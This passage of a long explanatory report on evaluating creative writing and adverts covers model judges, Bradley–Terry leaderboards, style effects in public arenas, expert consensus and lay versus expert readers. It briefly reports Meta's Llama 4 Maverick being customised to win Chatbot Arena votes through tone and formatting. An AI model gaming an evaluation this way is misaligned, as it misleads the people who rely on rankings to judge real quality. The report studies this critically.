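The manager has the model judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose the same idea wins both times in 70 of 100 pairs, and whichever idea comes first wins in the other 30. If model A's ideas always came first, a single pass would give A all 30 of those wins. Random order would divide them roughly equally between the two models, but the manager wouldn't know which verdicts depended on position. With two passes, she can identify those verdicts and count them as draws. Verdicts can also change by chance,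 so she should repeat some pairs in the same order to see how often that happens.

A copywriter would remember the first pass, so with human judges the manager has to rely on random order. Position may matter little to people anyway. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on the French government's site Compar:IA and found that the first of the two models won 49.94% of the time.

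### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns pairwise votes into one score per competitor. It assumes that odds multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 3 to 2, and B's odds of beating C are also 3 to 2, then A's odds of beating C should be 9 to 4.

The formula follows from this assumption. Take any language model as a reference and call each model's odds of beating it that model's strength, s. A's odds against B are A's odds against the reference multiplied by the reference's odds against B, or s_A × 1/s_B. Odds of s_A to s_B correspond to a probability of s_A / (s_A + s_B). Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of each strength, θ, which turns the ratio into a difference:

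P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Suppose the copywriters compare each pair of models 100 times. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 70 to 30, so A has 130 wins, B has 100 and C has 70. A program adjusts the scores until the formula predicts these totals, which also makes the observed votes as probable as possible. A's score is then 0.417, B's is 0 and C's is −0.417. These scores give A a 60.3% chance of beating B and a 69.7% chance of beating C, so it would be expected to win 130 of its 200 comparisons.

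Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Many leaderboards set the average at 1000 and scale the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A leads B by 72 points. Converting scores back into probabilities helps because a lead that looks large can mean a modest advantage. Bhat and colleagues found a gap of 0.45 between the best and worst of their 16 models, so the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time.

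The formula also predicts results for pairs that no one has compared, which saves a lot of judging. But it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of those wins is by 60 to 40, all three models score 0 and the formula predicts 50 to 50 for every pair.

### Does a blind vote measure quality alone?

Hiding names doesn't hide a model's habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes differences in how models open an answer, choose words and use headings, lists and bold text. A judge who knows these habits may recognise the author, and one who doesn't may still like or dislike them. (Readers' response to writing that sounds like AI comes up again with lay readers.)

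The largest body of evidence comes from public arenas, websites where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that the ranking on its site, Chatbot Arena, changed when adjusted for length and formatting. The method, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each difference in presentation. If d is the difference in bold text between the answers from models A and B, A's log odds of winning become θ_A − θ_B + γd. LMSYS estimates γ and the models' scores, θ_A and θ_B, together from the votes.

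An answer's length can strongly affect how people vote. On the site run by Scale AI, answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Tone also mattered in Arena's *Sentiment Control*, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

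Developers can take advantage of such preferences. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model was among those that fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting.

The analysis of Compar:IA is more recent and includes creative tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it had one standard deviation more of a presentation feature than the other answer. After they controlled for length, vocabulary and other formatting, bold text raised the odds by 11%, which would turn an even chance of winning into a 52.6% chance. Varied vocabulary raised the odds by 16.8%. When they adjusted only for formatting, bold text raised the odds by 15% for writing tasks and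 19% for requests for ideas, although they sorted the tasks with a rough keyword search.

Small advantages add up when a model has the same habits in every answer. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, turning on the live leaderboard's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

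These shifts don't prove that the ranking adjusted for formatting is better. Stronger models may use more structure because it makes an answer clearer, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. The adjusted ranking matched all seven slightly less well, though none of the differences was conclusive. These tests also couldn't show which ranking better reflects skill at writing adverts.

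A blind vote therefore measures preference for a text as presented, and how much of the presentation counts as quality depends on the job. Bold text adds nothing to a 50-word campaign idea, but layout is part of a finished poster. Varied vocabulary may be part of what makes a story good, so adjusting for it could penalise good writing. To measure the effect of formatting alone, researchers would have to show some judges a text with formatting and others the same text without it. The Marlow manager can remove the bold text and set a word limit before anyone votes, without waiting for that experiment.

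Removing names doesn't stop judges from recognising work they have read before. If the manager mixes the models' ideas with past campaigns, an experienced copywriter will recognise some of the campaigns. A well-known advert, or Queneau's book, may also be in a model judge's training data. Marklová and colleagues asked readers whether they recognised any of the poems and whether they knew three of the poets, and found no sign that familiarity improved their guesses. That is reassuring about their experiment, but famous slogans are much easier to recognise than Czech nonsense verse. The manager could use unpublished work, or ask judges after the vote whether they had seen either idea before and analyse the votes on recognised ideas separately.

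Blinding also doesn't affect who takes part. Bhat and colleagues' practitioners volunteered through trade bodies, so they may have been more curious about AI than those who didn't volunteer. Scale AI's users had a median age of 31, and 89% had a college degree. Compar:IA's public data don't identify users, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't check whether some people had voted many times. If Marlow's buyers are mostly over 60, a perfectly blind vote among young graduates could still pick the wrong campaign.

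## What practitioners know, and the limits of their judgement

A manager with two campaign ideas and no way to test them will usually ask a professional which is better. The argument for trusting the answer is that the craft has standards, so quality is not only a matter of personal taste, and that training and practice teach people to recognize those standards. If that is right, trained judges should reach the same verdicts even when they work separately.

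The premises need evidence beyond agreement among panel members, since a shared taste can also produce agreement.

### Standards and training

Some evidence for shared standards comes from fiction. For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight writers, writing teachers and writing students how they would assess the creativity of a short story. They made 126 suggestions, which the researchers sorted into 14 groups. Most of the eight wanted characters with some depth and five wanted fresh thinking without clichés, but only one mentioned the ending. They seem to share some core standards and differ on the rest. The researchers may have caused part of the overlap by having everyone work under the same four headings.

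Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paid online workers struggled to tell AI-written stories from human ones, while English teachers did not. The teachers evidently noticed differences that the workers missed, perhaps because of their training or perhaps because they read more carefully.

Some evidence on how people come to share a standard comes from research on food-safety inspectors, described in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but more rules did not. If copywriters learn the same way, from colleagues' criticism of their drafts, they could come to agree on things that no handbook contains, although a mere fashion could also spread this way.

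### Agreement as the definition of quality

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the Consensual Assessment Technique, which uses agreement between experts to assess products instead of people. Amabile recalls in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* that when she was a graduate student in the 1970s, the best-known creativity research compared celebrated architects, mathematicians and writers with less accomplished peers.

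A researcher using the technique might collect 20 poems and ask several people who know poetry to rate how creative each one is compared with the others. The judges work alone, because a confident judge could sway the others and produce the agreement that the researcher wants to measure. They get no rubric or definition of creativity. The researcher uses each poem's average rating as its score, but the scores are valid only if the judges' ratings agree closely enough.

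The underlying definition is that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Suitable observers are "those familiar with the domain", a phrase quoted in Jeffries's *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (2012). Jeffries points out that this definition removes the need for explicit criteria, because judges can agree that one poem is more creative than another without knowing why.

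Researchers consider the technique a "gold standard", according to *A scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries. Spangher and colleagues quote a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that reported "an extremely high level" of agreement among judges about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories.

The definition is circular. If creativity is whatever the experts agree on, they can't all be wrong, and anyone who thinks a panel of copywriters overrates silence has no way to show it. The definition also doesn't settle what to do when two expert groups disagree. In 1975 a writer called Ross retyped a novel that had won the National Book Award and sent it to publishers under another name. Houghton Mifflin replied that its readers admired the style but that the book "doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". The award's judges and the publisher's readers all knew the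 domain, but they may have been answering different questions, since a publisher also has to think about selling an unknown author. It is safest to treat a panel's consensus as the opinion of that part of the craft at that time.

### Fourteen questions about 48 stories

Chakrabarty and colleagues turned their 14 groups of suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions, which they called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), after an older test of creative thinking. One question is whether the ending feels "natural and earned". Another is whether the story has a second level of meaning below the surface. They based the study on Amabile's technique but kept only her reliance on independent experts. Unlike her judges, theirs used the questions as a shared rubric.

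They took 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and had GPT-4 summarise each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story of similar length from that sentence, making 48 stories in all. Ten new experts, who were writing teachers, literary agents and writers with postgraduate degrees, judged the stories in groups of four that shared a plot, without seeing who had written each one. Three experts read each group, answered all 14 questions about every story, gave reasons, and then ranked the four. A session took about two and a half hours and paid $80.

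The average kappa for a single question was 0.41, with a range from 0.27 to 0.66. When the researchers counted how many of the 14 tests each story had passed, the experts' totals correlated at 0.69. Kappa and correlation are different scales, but totals should agree better than single answers, partly because adding up 14 answers evens out the erratic ones and partly because two experts may find a story equally weak for different reasons, such as its dialogue or its pacing.

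The 0.69 correlation also depends heavily on the choice of stories. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the three models' stories passed between 8.7% and 30.0%. If two experts agreed only on these four averages, and their totals otherwise varied at random with a standard deviation of 2.7 tests, their totals would still correlate at 0.69. The study therefore doesn't show that experts can agree on which of two *New Yorker* stories, or which of two competent tea campaigns, is better.

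The pass rates are now history, because all three models are long out of date. The blinding was also imperfect. At the end of each session the experts guessed who had written each story, and they attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI. Anyone who came back for a second session knew that AI stories might be in the pile. (Agreement among trained fiction writers in 2025 and 2026 comes up with lay readers.)

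### How much can experts write down?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. If some of what copywriters know is tacit, no rubric will include all of it. In an October 2026 study, Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much a rubric leaves out.

The CreativePreferences dataset contains 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. These are choices people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. The texts come from fiction, humour, journalism, law, academic research, mathematics and coding, but not advertising. Only 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, and the rest come from totals of votes, likes and similar responses.

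The researchers set 42 tasks, each of which was to predict which texts people had preferred. For each task they compared up to three predictors:

- The first uses only checks that a program can run. For stories, one such check looks at paragraphing and the density of verbs as a rough sign of a rising plot.
- The second adds criteria stated in words, which a language model scores. One of these for stories is whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the text aloud.
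- The third is a language model trained on the texts and people's choices, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words.

The second predictor is in effect the best rubric the researchers could build. They showed language models preferred and rejected texts and had them propose criteria that might separate the two. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from sources such as professional guides, refined the wording, and kept the criteria that helped predict people's choices.

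To estimate what they had missed, they used a method from ecology that estimates how many species remain to be found from how often new searches turn up unfamiliar ones. For stories, expanding the rubric from 8 criteria to 144 raised its accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated limit of 0.668.

Accuracy here is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that wasn't preferred, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for upvotes on stories in the Reddit forum WritingPrompts. The last column compares each predictor's gain over guessing with the trained model's.

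| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of the trained model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 0.609 | 37% |
| Checks and written criteria | 0.665 | 57% |
| Trained model | 0.792 | 100% |

By this measure, people could put 57% of the predictable part of these readers' preferences into words. For whole fields, the figure was between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review, and at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism. Written criteria captured about 85% for upvotes on jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate.

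These percentages leave out anything that even the trained model couldn't predict, including a reader's private taste. They could also be too low if the trained model had learned something irrelevant to quality. Posting time alone predicted story upvotes with an accuracy of 0.829, higher than the trained model's. Among stories posted at similar points in the queue, the gap between the trained model and the criteria shrank by about 30%. Separately, the researchers removed everything in the trained model's scores that tracked 70 incidental features, and its accuracy fell to 0.737. The criteria, with an accuracy of 0.665, would achieve about 70% of that smaller gain over chance. So the gap for stories looks real, but its size is uncertain.

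Upvotes also come from ordinary readers, and the results for expert choices are less clear. Criteria predicted the picks for Wigleaf's annual list of very short fiction with an accuracy of 0.605, slightly better than the trained model's 0.593. This is weak evidence that editors can state their whole standard, because both accuracies were low and the trained model may have had too few examples, with about 400 chosen stories in the data, to learn the editors' taste.

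Criteria captured 61% for another expert decision, acceptance at an academic conference. On that task, the trained model fell below the criteria once the researchers removed the effect of incidental features, so they don't treat the gap between the two as settled. Across the tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. The study therefore gives firmer evidence about the unstated tastes of crowds than about those of practitioners.

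### What a rubric leaves out

The part that a rubric misses matters most when the rubric is used to choose between good candidates. When the criteria and the trained model selected different stories for the same prompt, readers had preferred the trained model's selection 1.5 times as often as the criteria's.

Spangher and colleagues also had both predictors rank pools of mostly AI-written stories. The criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top story under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The trained model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22. No readers voted on these stories, so nobody knows which choice was better. But a writer or model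 that follows the criteria will probably produce more scenes like the one between the master and apprentice, whether or not readers prefer them.

Novelty is particularly hard to judge because it depends on other texts. When the researchers asked a model judge whether a joke used a move that regular readers would find lazy or overused, it flagged 99% of jokes. It was given one joke at a time, with nothing to compare it with. The Marlow manager's rubric has the same weakness if its novelty scale starts at "any tea brand could run this". An experienced strategist can apply that scale from memory, but another judge may need a file of earlier tea adverts.

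Experts can score lower than novices on a rubric. Spangher and colleagues quote a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues of medical examinations, in which experienced clinicians got better overall ratings than trainees but did worse on checklists. One plausible reason is that experts skip steps they don't need. Similarly, a copywriter might leave a product benefit out of the text because the picture already shows it, even if the rubric requires it.

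The manager may still have good reason to keep her rubric. When the researchers asked a model judge a single overall question about each story, its accuracy was 0.607, compared with 0.669 for the criteria on the same test. With copywriters, she could ask for an overall choice first and rubric scores afterwards. If a copywriter chooses Four O'Clock but gives The Other Cup more points, the manager can ask the copywriter what the rubric missed, and perhaps add it.

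Spangher and colleagues tested many explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge, such as weak judges and badly worded criteria, and none fully explained it. They still decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, because they have no direct evidence that the trained model learned what people know but can't say. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a rubric by an experienced editor might have captured some of what the automatic search missed. The criteria also had to work for a language model, and a fellow practitioner might understand more by "an earned ending" than the model did.

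### Picking the advert that sells

The best-known evidence against experts concerns predicting sales, which is a different skill from judging creative work. For *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements* (2016), Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues asked marketers around the world which television adverts had sold more. The marketers were right no more often than chance. Hartnett and Kennedy's 2017 talk *How's Your Judgement?* gives the figure as 51%, from about 2,200 predictions by some 700 people at a global consumer goods company and its agencies.

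XICA's *The limitations of marketers' intuition about advertising effectiveness* gives more detail on the design, though XICA sells data analysis to marketers and has an interest in the conclusion. The marketers saw 16 adverts in pairs and chose the one in each pair that they expected to sell more. Manufacturers employed 616 of them and advertising agencies only 82, so most probably commissioned adverts rather than making them. That may not matter much, because Hartnett and Kennedy found that employer, length of service and responsibility for approving adverts made no difference to the results. People who knew the product category, or who worked in certain roles, did 5 to 10% better.

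The marketers could have averaged 51% without choosing at random. For example, 80% of them might have picked the winner in half of the pairs and 22% in the other half. They would then have agreed strongly with one another, but the majority would have been wrong in half of the pairs. Amabile's definition can't deal with this possibility, since sales are a standard outside the panel. The 16 adverts also make only eight pairs if each appears once, so a different set could have given a noticeably different result, however many people took part.

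Predicting sales may be hard for anyone. In *Creative that sells*, Hartnett and colleagues compared more than 150 creative devices in 312 television adverts with short-term sales, and noted that few general rules about what works hold across different conditions. Even asking consumers may not help much. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* reports that copy testing, in which researchers try adverts on a sample of consumers, identified the more effective advert in 59% of pairs. That study measured effectiveness by how well people remembered an advert the next day, not by sales.

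Marketers also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. People develop sound intuitions in what the psychologists Kahneman and Klein call high-validity environments, where feedback is quick and clear. A marketing manager hardly ever finds out how well a rejected advert would have worked, and sales after the advert she ran depend on much else. By contrast, a copywriter finds out the same afternoon whether her colleagues understood a joke.

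Pooling several people's predictions might help. Green, Armstrong and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion Principles Index*, found that combining three experts' predictions improved accuracy, and that a checklist of persuasion principles improved it more. They devised the checklist themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. In the television study, according to XICA, pooling improved accuracy only slightly, and only for some adverts. One would expect this if the marketers shared the same wrong ideas.

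### What the 51% leaves standing

The 2016 result covers only one question, about adverts that a company had already chosen to make and run. Marketers had presumably rejected many weaker ideas before then. If they are good at removing hopeless work, the remaining adverts will be closer in quality and harder to tell apart, so the study can't measure that skill. It also didn't compare the marketers with shoppers, so it doesn't show that lay people would have predicted sales any better.

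Practitioners know much about craft and fit that doesn't depend on forecasting sales. A media planner would point out that the three minutes of silence in Four O'Clock fill six standard 30-second radio slots, and that the station may object to dead air. A copywriter would notice that the true stories in The Other Cup need the consent of the people in them. The manager can check both points with a few phone calls.

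Judging brand risk is different again because disasters are rare. Suppose one campaign idea in a hundred would seriously offend customers. A strategist who reliably catches it could be worth her fee even if she is no better than chance at predicting which of the other 99 will sell most. Accuracy on pairs of ordinary adverts doesn't measure this skill, so it remains unclear whether practitioners have it. Those who claim to have it should be able to point to cases.

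The finding does count against letting the most senior person settle an argument about sales. If Marlow's marketing director prefers Four O'Clock because she is sure it will sell more tea, her years in the job and her power to approve the campaign are poor reasons to believe her. She would learn more by running each campaign in a few similar towns and comparing how many boxes sell.

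## Lay readers and crowd raters: different taste or poor judgement?

Critics of crowd ratings make two complaints. One is that paid raters rush or hand the job to a chatbot. The other is that they work carefully but reward the wrong things, such as text that is easy to read. Researchers can do something about careless work, but screening raters won't make lay readers judge like experts.

### Careless work

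Random clicking makes a preference look weaker but can't reverse it. Suppose 60% of tea buyers prefer The Other Cup to Four O'Clock, and a quarter of the Marlow manager's raters click without reading. Half of that quarter will pick The Other Cup by chance, so its share only falls to 57.5% (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 50). Raters who always click on the left have the same effect, provided a program randomises the sides.

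Raters who ask a chatbot are a bigger problem, because their answers may all lean the same way. If the careless quarter of raters paste both ideas into a chatbot that prefers Four O'Clock, a quarter of the opinions the manager paid for will be the chatbot's instead of people's. The Other Cup's share then falls to 45%, and the wrong idea wins.

In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a summary-writing task. The estimate is now old, and it doesn't carry over directly to judging, because a chatbot saves a lot of effort on a summary, while a rater who doesn't care which idea wins can click an answer without help.

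Researchers often make raters explain their choices, which discourages random clicking but also gives raters a writing task and so a reason to use a chatbot. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a large study of literary writing, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) checked the explanations with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They excluded anyone who had used AI to write explanations or who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. They also flagged explanations that were generic, off topic or inconsistent with the choice. Their general readers came from the recruitment site Prolific, where they needed a perfect record of accepted work.

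These checks have gaps. Two passages could total 900 words, and a rater would have to read 1,800 words a minute to finish them in the minimum time allowed. Nobody reads that fast, so the time limit only catches blatant skipping. Pangram can't identify a rater who gets a verdict from a chatbot and then explains it in her own words. Having to give a reason may also change the verdict, because raters can point to clarity more easily than to rhythm. Still, most people who pass all the checks have probably read the texts.

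### Twenty-eight writers and 516 general readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether language models could imitate famous authors as well as trained writers could, and whether trained and untrained readers would agree about the results. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American postgraduate degree in creative writing. The researchers and five doctoral students of literature chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Stephen King and Han Kang.

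For each author, three of the writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote a passage of up to 450 words. All six had the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what should happen in the new passage. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with one by a model.

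In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on texts they chose. They bought the works of 30 of the authors, all living, cut the books into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate version of the model for each author to write the passages from the descriptions. Each model wrote one new passage for a scene whose original they had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4o corrected grammar and inconsistencies in the output. The researchers paired each new passage with all three human attempts, which made 90 pairs.

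The 28 writers then served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain. Three experts judged each pair, along with 19 general readers in the first round and 21 in the second. None of the judges knew who or what had written the passages. For half of the 10,920 judgements, they chose the better-written passage. For the other half, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

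| AI text | Question | Judges | Chose AI | Odds ratio | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Experts | 27% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Quality | General readers | 57% | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | Experts | 29% | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General readers | 51% | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Experts | 58% | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General readers | 70% | 5.42 | 0.12 |
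| Fine-tuned | Style | Experts | 74% | 8.16 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General readers | 80% | 16.65 | 0.26 |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because the researchers' statistical model counts each choice twice, once as a win for one passage and once as a loss for the other. This makes each odds ratio roughly the square of the ordinary odds. The experts' odds ratio of 0.13 means that they chose the human passage about 2.7 times as often as the AI one, not eight times as often. The general readers' 5.42 means that they chose the fine-tuned AI passage about 2.3 times as often as the human one.

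The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted text. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI text, general readers by a wider margin. All the models are now old, so we can learn more from the study about the judges than about what current models can do.

The second round also used only 30 AI passages, and the published margins of error account for variation between readers but not between passages. A few unusually good passages don't explain the overall result, since the AI won more than half of the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors. But seven in eight of those votes came from general readers, so the experts' 58% is less certain.

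Unpaid readers seem to have the same preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. Quiz-takers have no reason to rush for a fee, so their answers are another reason to doubt that carelessness explains the general readers' choices.

### Noise and taste

On the quality of prompted text, the kappas imply that two experts made the same choice about 77% of the time, and two general readers only about 55%. One general reader's choice is therefore a very poor predictor of another's.

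With enough readers, however, much of this noise averages out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of how much if we use kappa in place of the correlation between two raters:

- three experts: 3 × 0.41 / (1 + 2 × 0.41) = 0.68
- 19 general readers: 19 × 0.08 / (1 + 18 × 0.08) = 0.62

By this estimate, 24 general readers would be as reliable as three experts. The two panels that judged each pair were therefore almost equally reliable, but one group chose the AI 27% of the time and the other 57%. Recruiting more general readers would make their average steadier without moving it closer to the experts'. Narayanan's study, in which experts and crowd raters scored news summaries, showed a similar pattern. Both panels were reliable, but their averages were almost unrelated.

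The 2023 study of 48 stories did not show whether experts could agree on texts of similar quality. The fine-tuned passages are a harder test of agreement, because the AI and human versions won nearly equally often. Experts' kappa for quality was 0.67, which implies that two experts made the same choice on about 84% of pairs. This is good evidence that trained fiction writers can agree on close comparisons.

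The 28 experts' agreement isn't evidence that they are right. They may agree because their training taught them to notice things that other readers miss, or because it gave them all the same preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, cites the critic Mark McGurl's history of American creative writing programmes. The programmes' slogan changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the next two decades.

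The experts had also written the human passages, so in the first round they may have liked the kind of prose that people with their training produce. Loyalty to that prose can't fully explain their judgements, since they later preferred the fine-tuned model's. But that model had been trained on authors such as George Saunders and Marilynne Robinson, whom the experts' writing programmes are likely to admire.

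### Writing that sounds like AI

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the first round, the experts tended to avoid passages that Pangram scored as likely to be AI-written. Their estimated chance of choosing a passage as the better written fell from 69% at a detection score of 0.1 to 31% at 0.9. For general readers, the chance rose from 44% to 56%, so they seem to have been slightly drawn to the qualities that put the experts off.

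Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude list the clichés in each passage and kept those that two of the researchers, working separately, also considered clichés. Passages with more clichés tended to have higher detection scores (a correlation of 0.60), but clichés explained only about 16% of the link between a high score and the experts' dislike. Adding two other measures of style raised this to about 25%.

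Nearly all the prompted AI passages had detection scores close to 1 and nearly all the human ones close to 0, so the score was nearly equivalent to authorship. This weakens the analysis, because the experts may have disliked a recognisable AI style or something else about the AI passages, such as flat characters, and the score can't be used to tell which. The score is also of little use for the second round, because 3% of 30 fine-tuned passages is a single passage.

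### The reasons each group gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon used an earlier sample of 131 general readers, with five judging each pair, and took the majority verdict. The experts' majority preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the first-round pairs and the general readers' majority in 44.0%, so the two majorities disagreed on at least 58 of the 150 pairs. After fine-tuning, the experts' majority preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and the general readers' majority in 68.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, although there was a clear one in the later sample of 516. With a kappa of 0.08, the combined verdict of five general readers has a reliability of only about 0.30, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected in the smaller sample.

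The general readers mostly praised passages that flowed well, were organised or were easy to follow. They called writing moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. The experts wrote more (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often quoted the lines they were discussing. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what a detail revealed about a character, and whether an image served the theme. They marked passages down for repetition and for explaining too much.

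Part of this difference may come from the instructions, which told judges to consider coherence, "fluency (natural and smooth writing)" and effectiveness. A general reader who praised the flow was following them. The experts had the same instructions but looked beyond flow, though perhaps not always. The researchers later interviewed 21 of the experts, and one admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps choosing an easier passage over a more unusual one.

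Some of the general readers' comments do show a lack of knowledge. One reader of a David Foster Wallace imitation asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for very long sentences, so their length would be a poor reason to call the passage a bad imitation, but it is fair to complain that they make the passage unpleasant to read.

In other cases, both readers noticed the same thing. For an imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, the writers and models had to describe a man who comes out to everyone he knows in one email and gets only mild replies. An expert chose a version full of internet slang because it had a "much more idiosyncratic narrative voice". A general reader found that version hard to grasp, had to reread parts of it, and preferred the plainer one. Both noticed that the slangy version was unusual and demanding, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the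 effort. The fine-tuned model wrote the slangy version and a trained writer wrote the plain one, so general readers don't always prefer machine writing.

### Short stories and reading experience

An experiment with very short stories found an even sharper split. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 ordinary people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The judges rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale. Two experts gave the human stories an average of 3.58 and the AI stories 2.33. For 96 non-experts, the averages were 2.45 and 3.65. (Three model judges sided with the non-experts.)

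The experts were psychology graduate students with some experience of creative writing, so they aren't practitioners in the sense used here. They tended to give higher ratings to stories whose content differed most from other stories using the same three words. Non-experts gave higher ratings to stories with a wider range of words and lower ratings to more unusual stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complex language makes stories seem more creative than they are to untrained readers.

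Another possible explanation is that the experts had read far more of the stories. They rated all 431, while the non-experts rated about 14 each on average. The AI stories were repetitive, with "in the heart of the" occurring 33 times and "once upon a time in" 11 times. Someone reading all the stories will soon tire of repetition that a reader of 14 may hardly notice. A researcher could test whether training or exposure caused the split by having some non-experts rate all the stories.

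The same thing could happen with tea campaigns. A copywriter who has read a hundred AI-written ideas may be tired of true stories about kind neighbours and mark The Other Cup down for being another one. A tea buyer will probably see only the campaign that runs. If the manager wants to know how buyers will react, she should give each rater only a few ideas. She needs a rater who has seen other brands' campaigns if she is worried that hers will resemble all of them.

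The non-experts correctly identified whether a story was by a person or an AI 81% of the time, and the experts 94% of the time. The non-experts must therefore have given high ratings to many stories that they correctly took to be by AI. The experts were guessing the authorship of the same stories they rated, so they may have marked some down because they recognised them as AI-written.

### Two reader profiles

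"Expert" and "lay" may be only rough labels for two ways of reading. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for different ways of reading in five existing datasets, which contained 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of themes and changes of mood. For each reader, they used a program to learn which differences in these features best predicted the story that the reader had rated higher in a pair. They then grouped readers who responded to similar features, without using any information about expertise.

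The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave the most weight to readability and sentence complexity. The second, mostly experts, gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional tone. Marco and colleagues conclude that there may be no universal standard of good writing, and that studies of AI fiction have reached conflicting results partly because they used different kinds of reader.

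However, the lay readers and the experts had mostly judged different texts. One lay dataset consisted of film synopses of about 80 words, which leave little room for changes of mood, and a feature that hardly varies can't predict preferences. The AI texts were also compared with different kinds of human writing. Lay readers compared synopses by a small language model with ordinary ones from film databases, and preferred the AI version in 58% of comparisons. In the 48-story study, the human stories came from the *New Yorker*, and experts preferred the AI version in 2% of comparisons. The profiles may therefore partly reflect differences between the texts rather than between the readers.

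The best evidence that these groups describe readers comes from ten creative writing students who all rated stories written from a single prompt. Each group included some of the students, so differences between datasets can't be the only cause. But each student rated only 13 stories, which is very few for learning how 17 features affect someone's taste. The experiment with 516 general readers is stronger evidence of a real split, because both groups judged the same pairs.

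### What is known about adverts

None of the comparisons above between experts and lay readers used adverts. Some studies show which adverts lay people choose, but hardly any compare those choices with practitioners'. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which participants chose between adverts made by AI and adverts made by human experts. In the first, 400 participants saw adverts tailored to personality traits and chose the AI advert 51.1% of the time, a result that could easily be chance.

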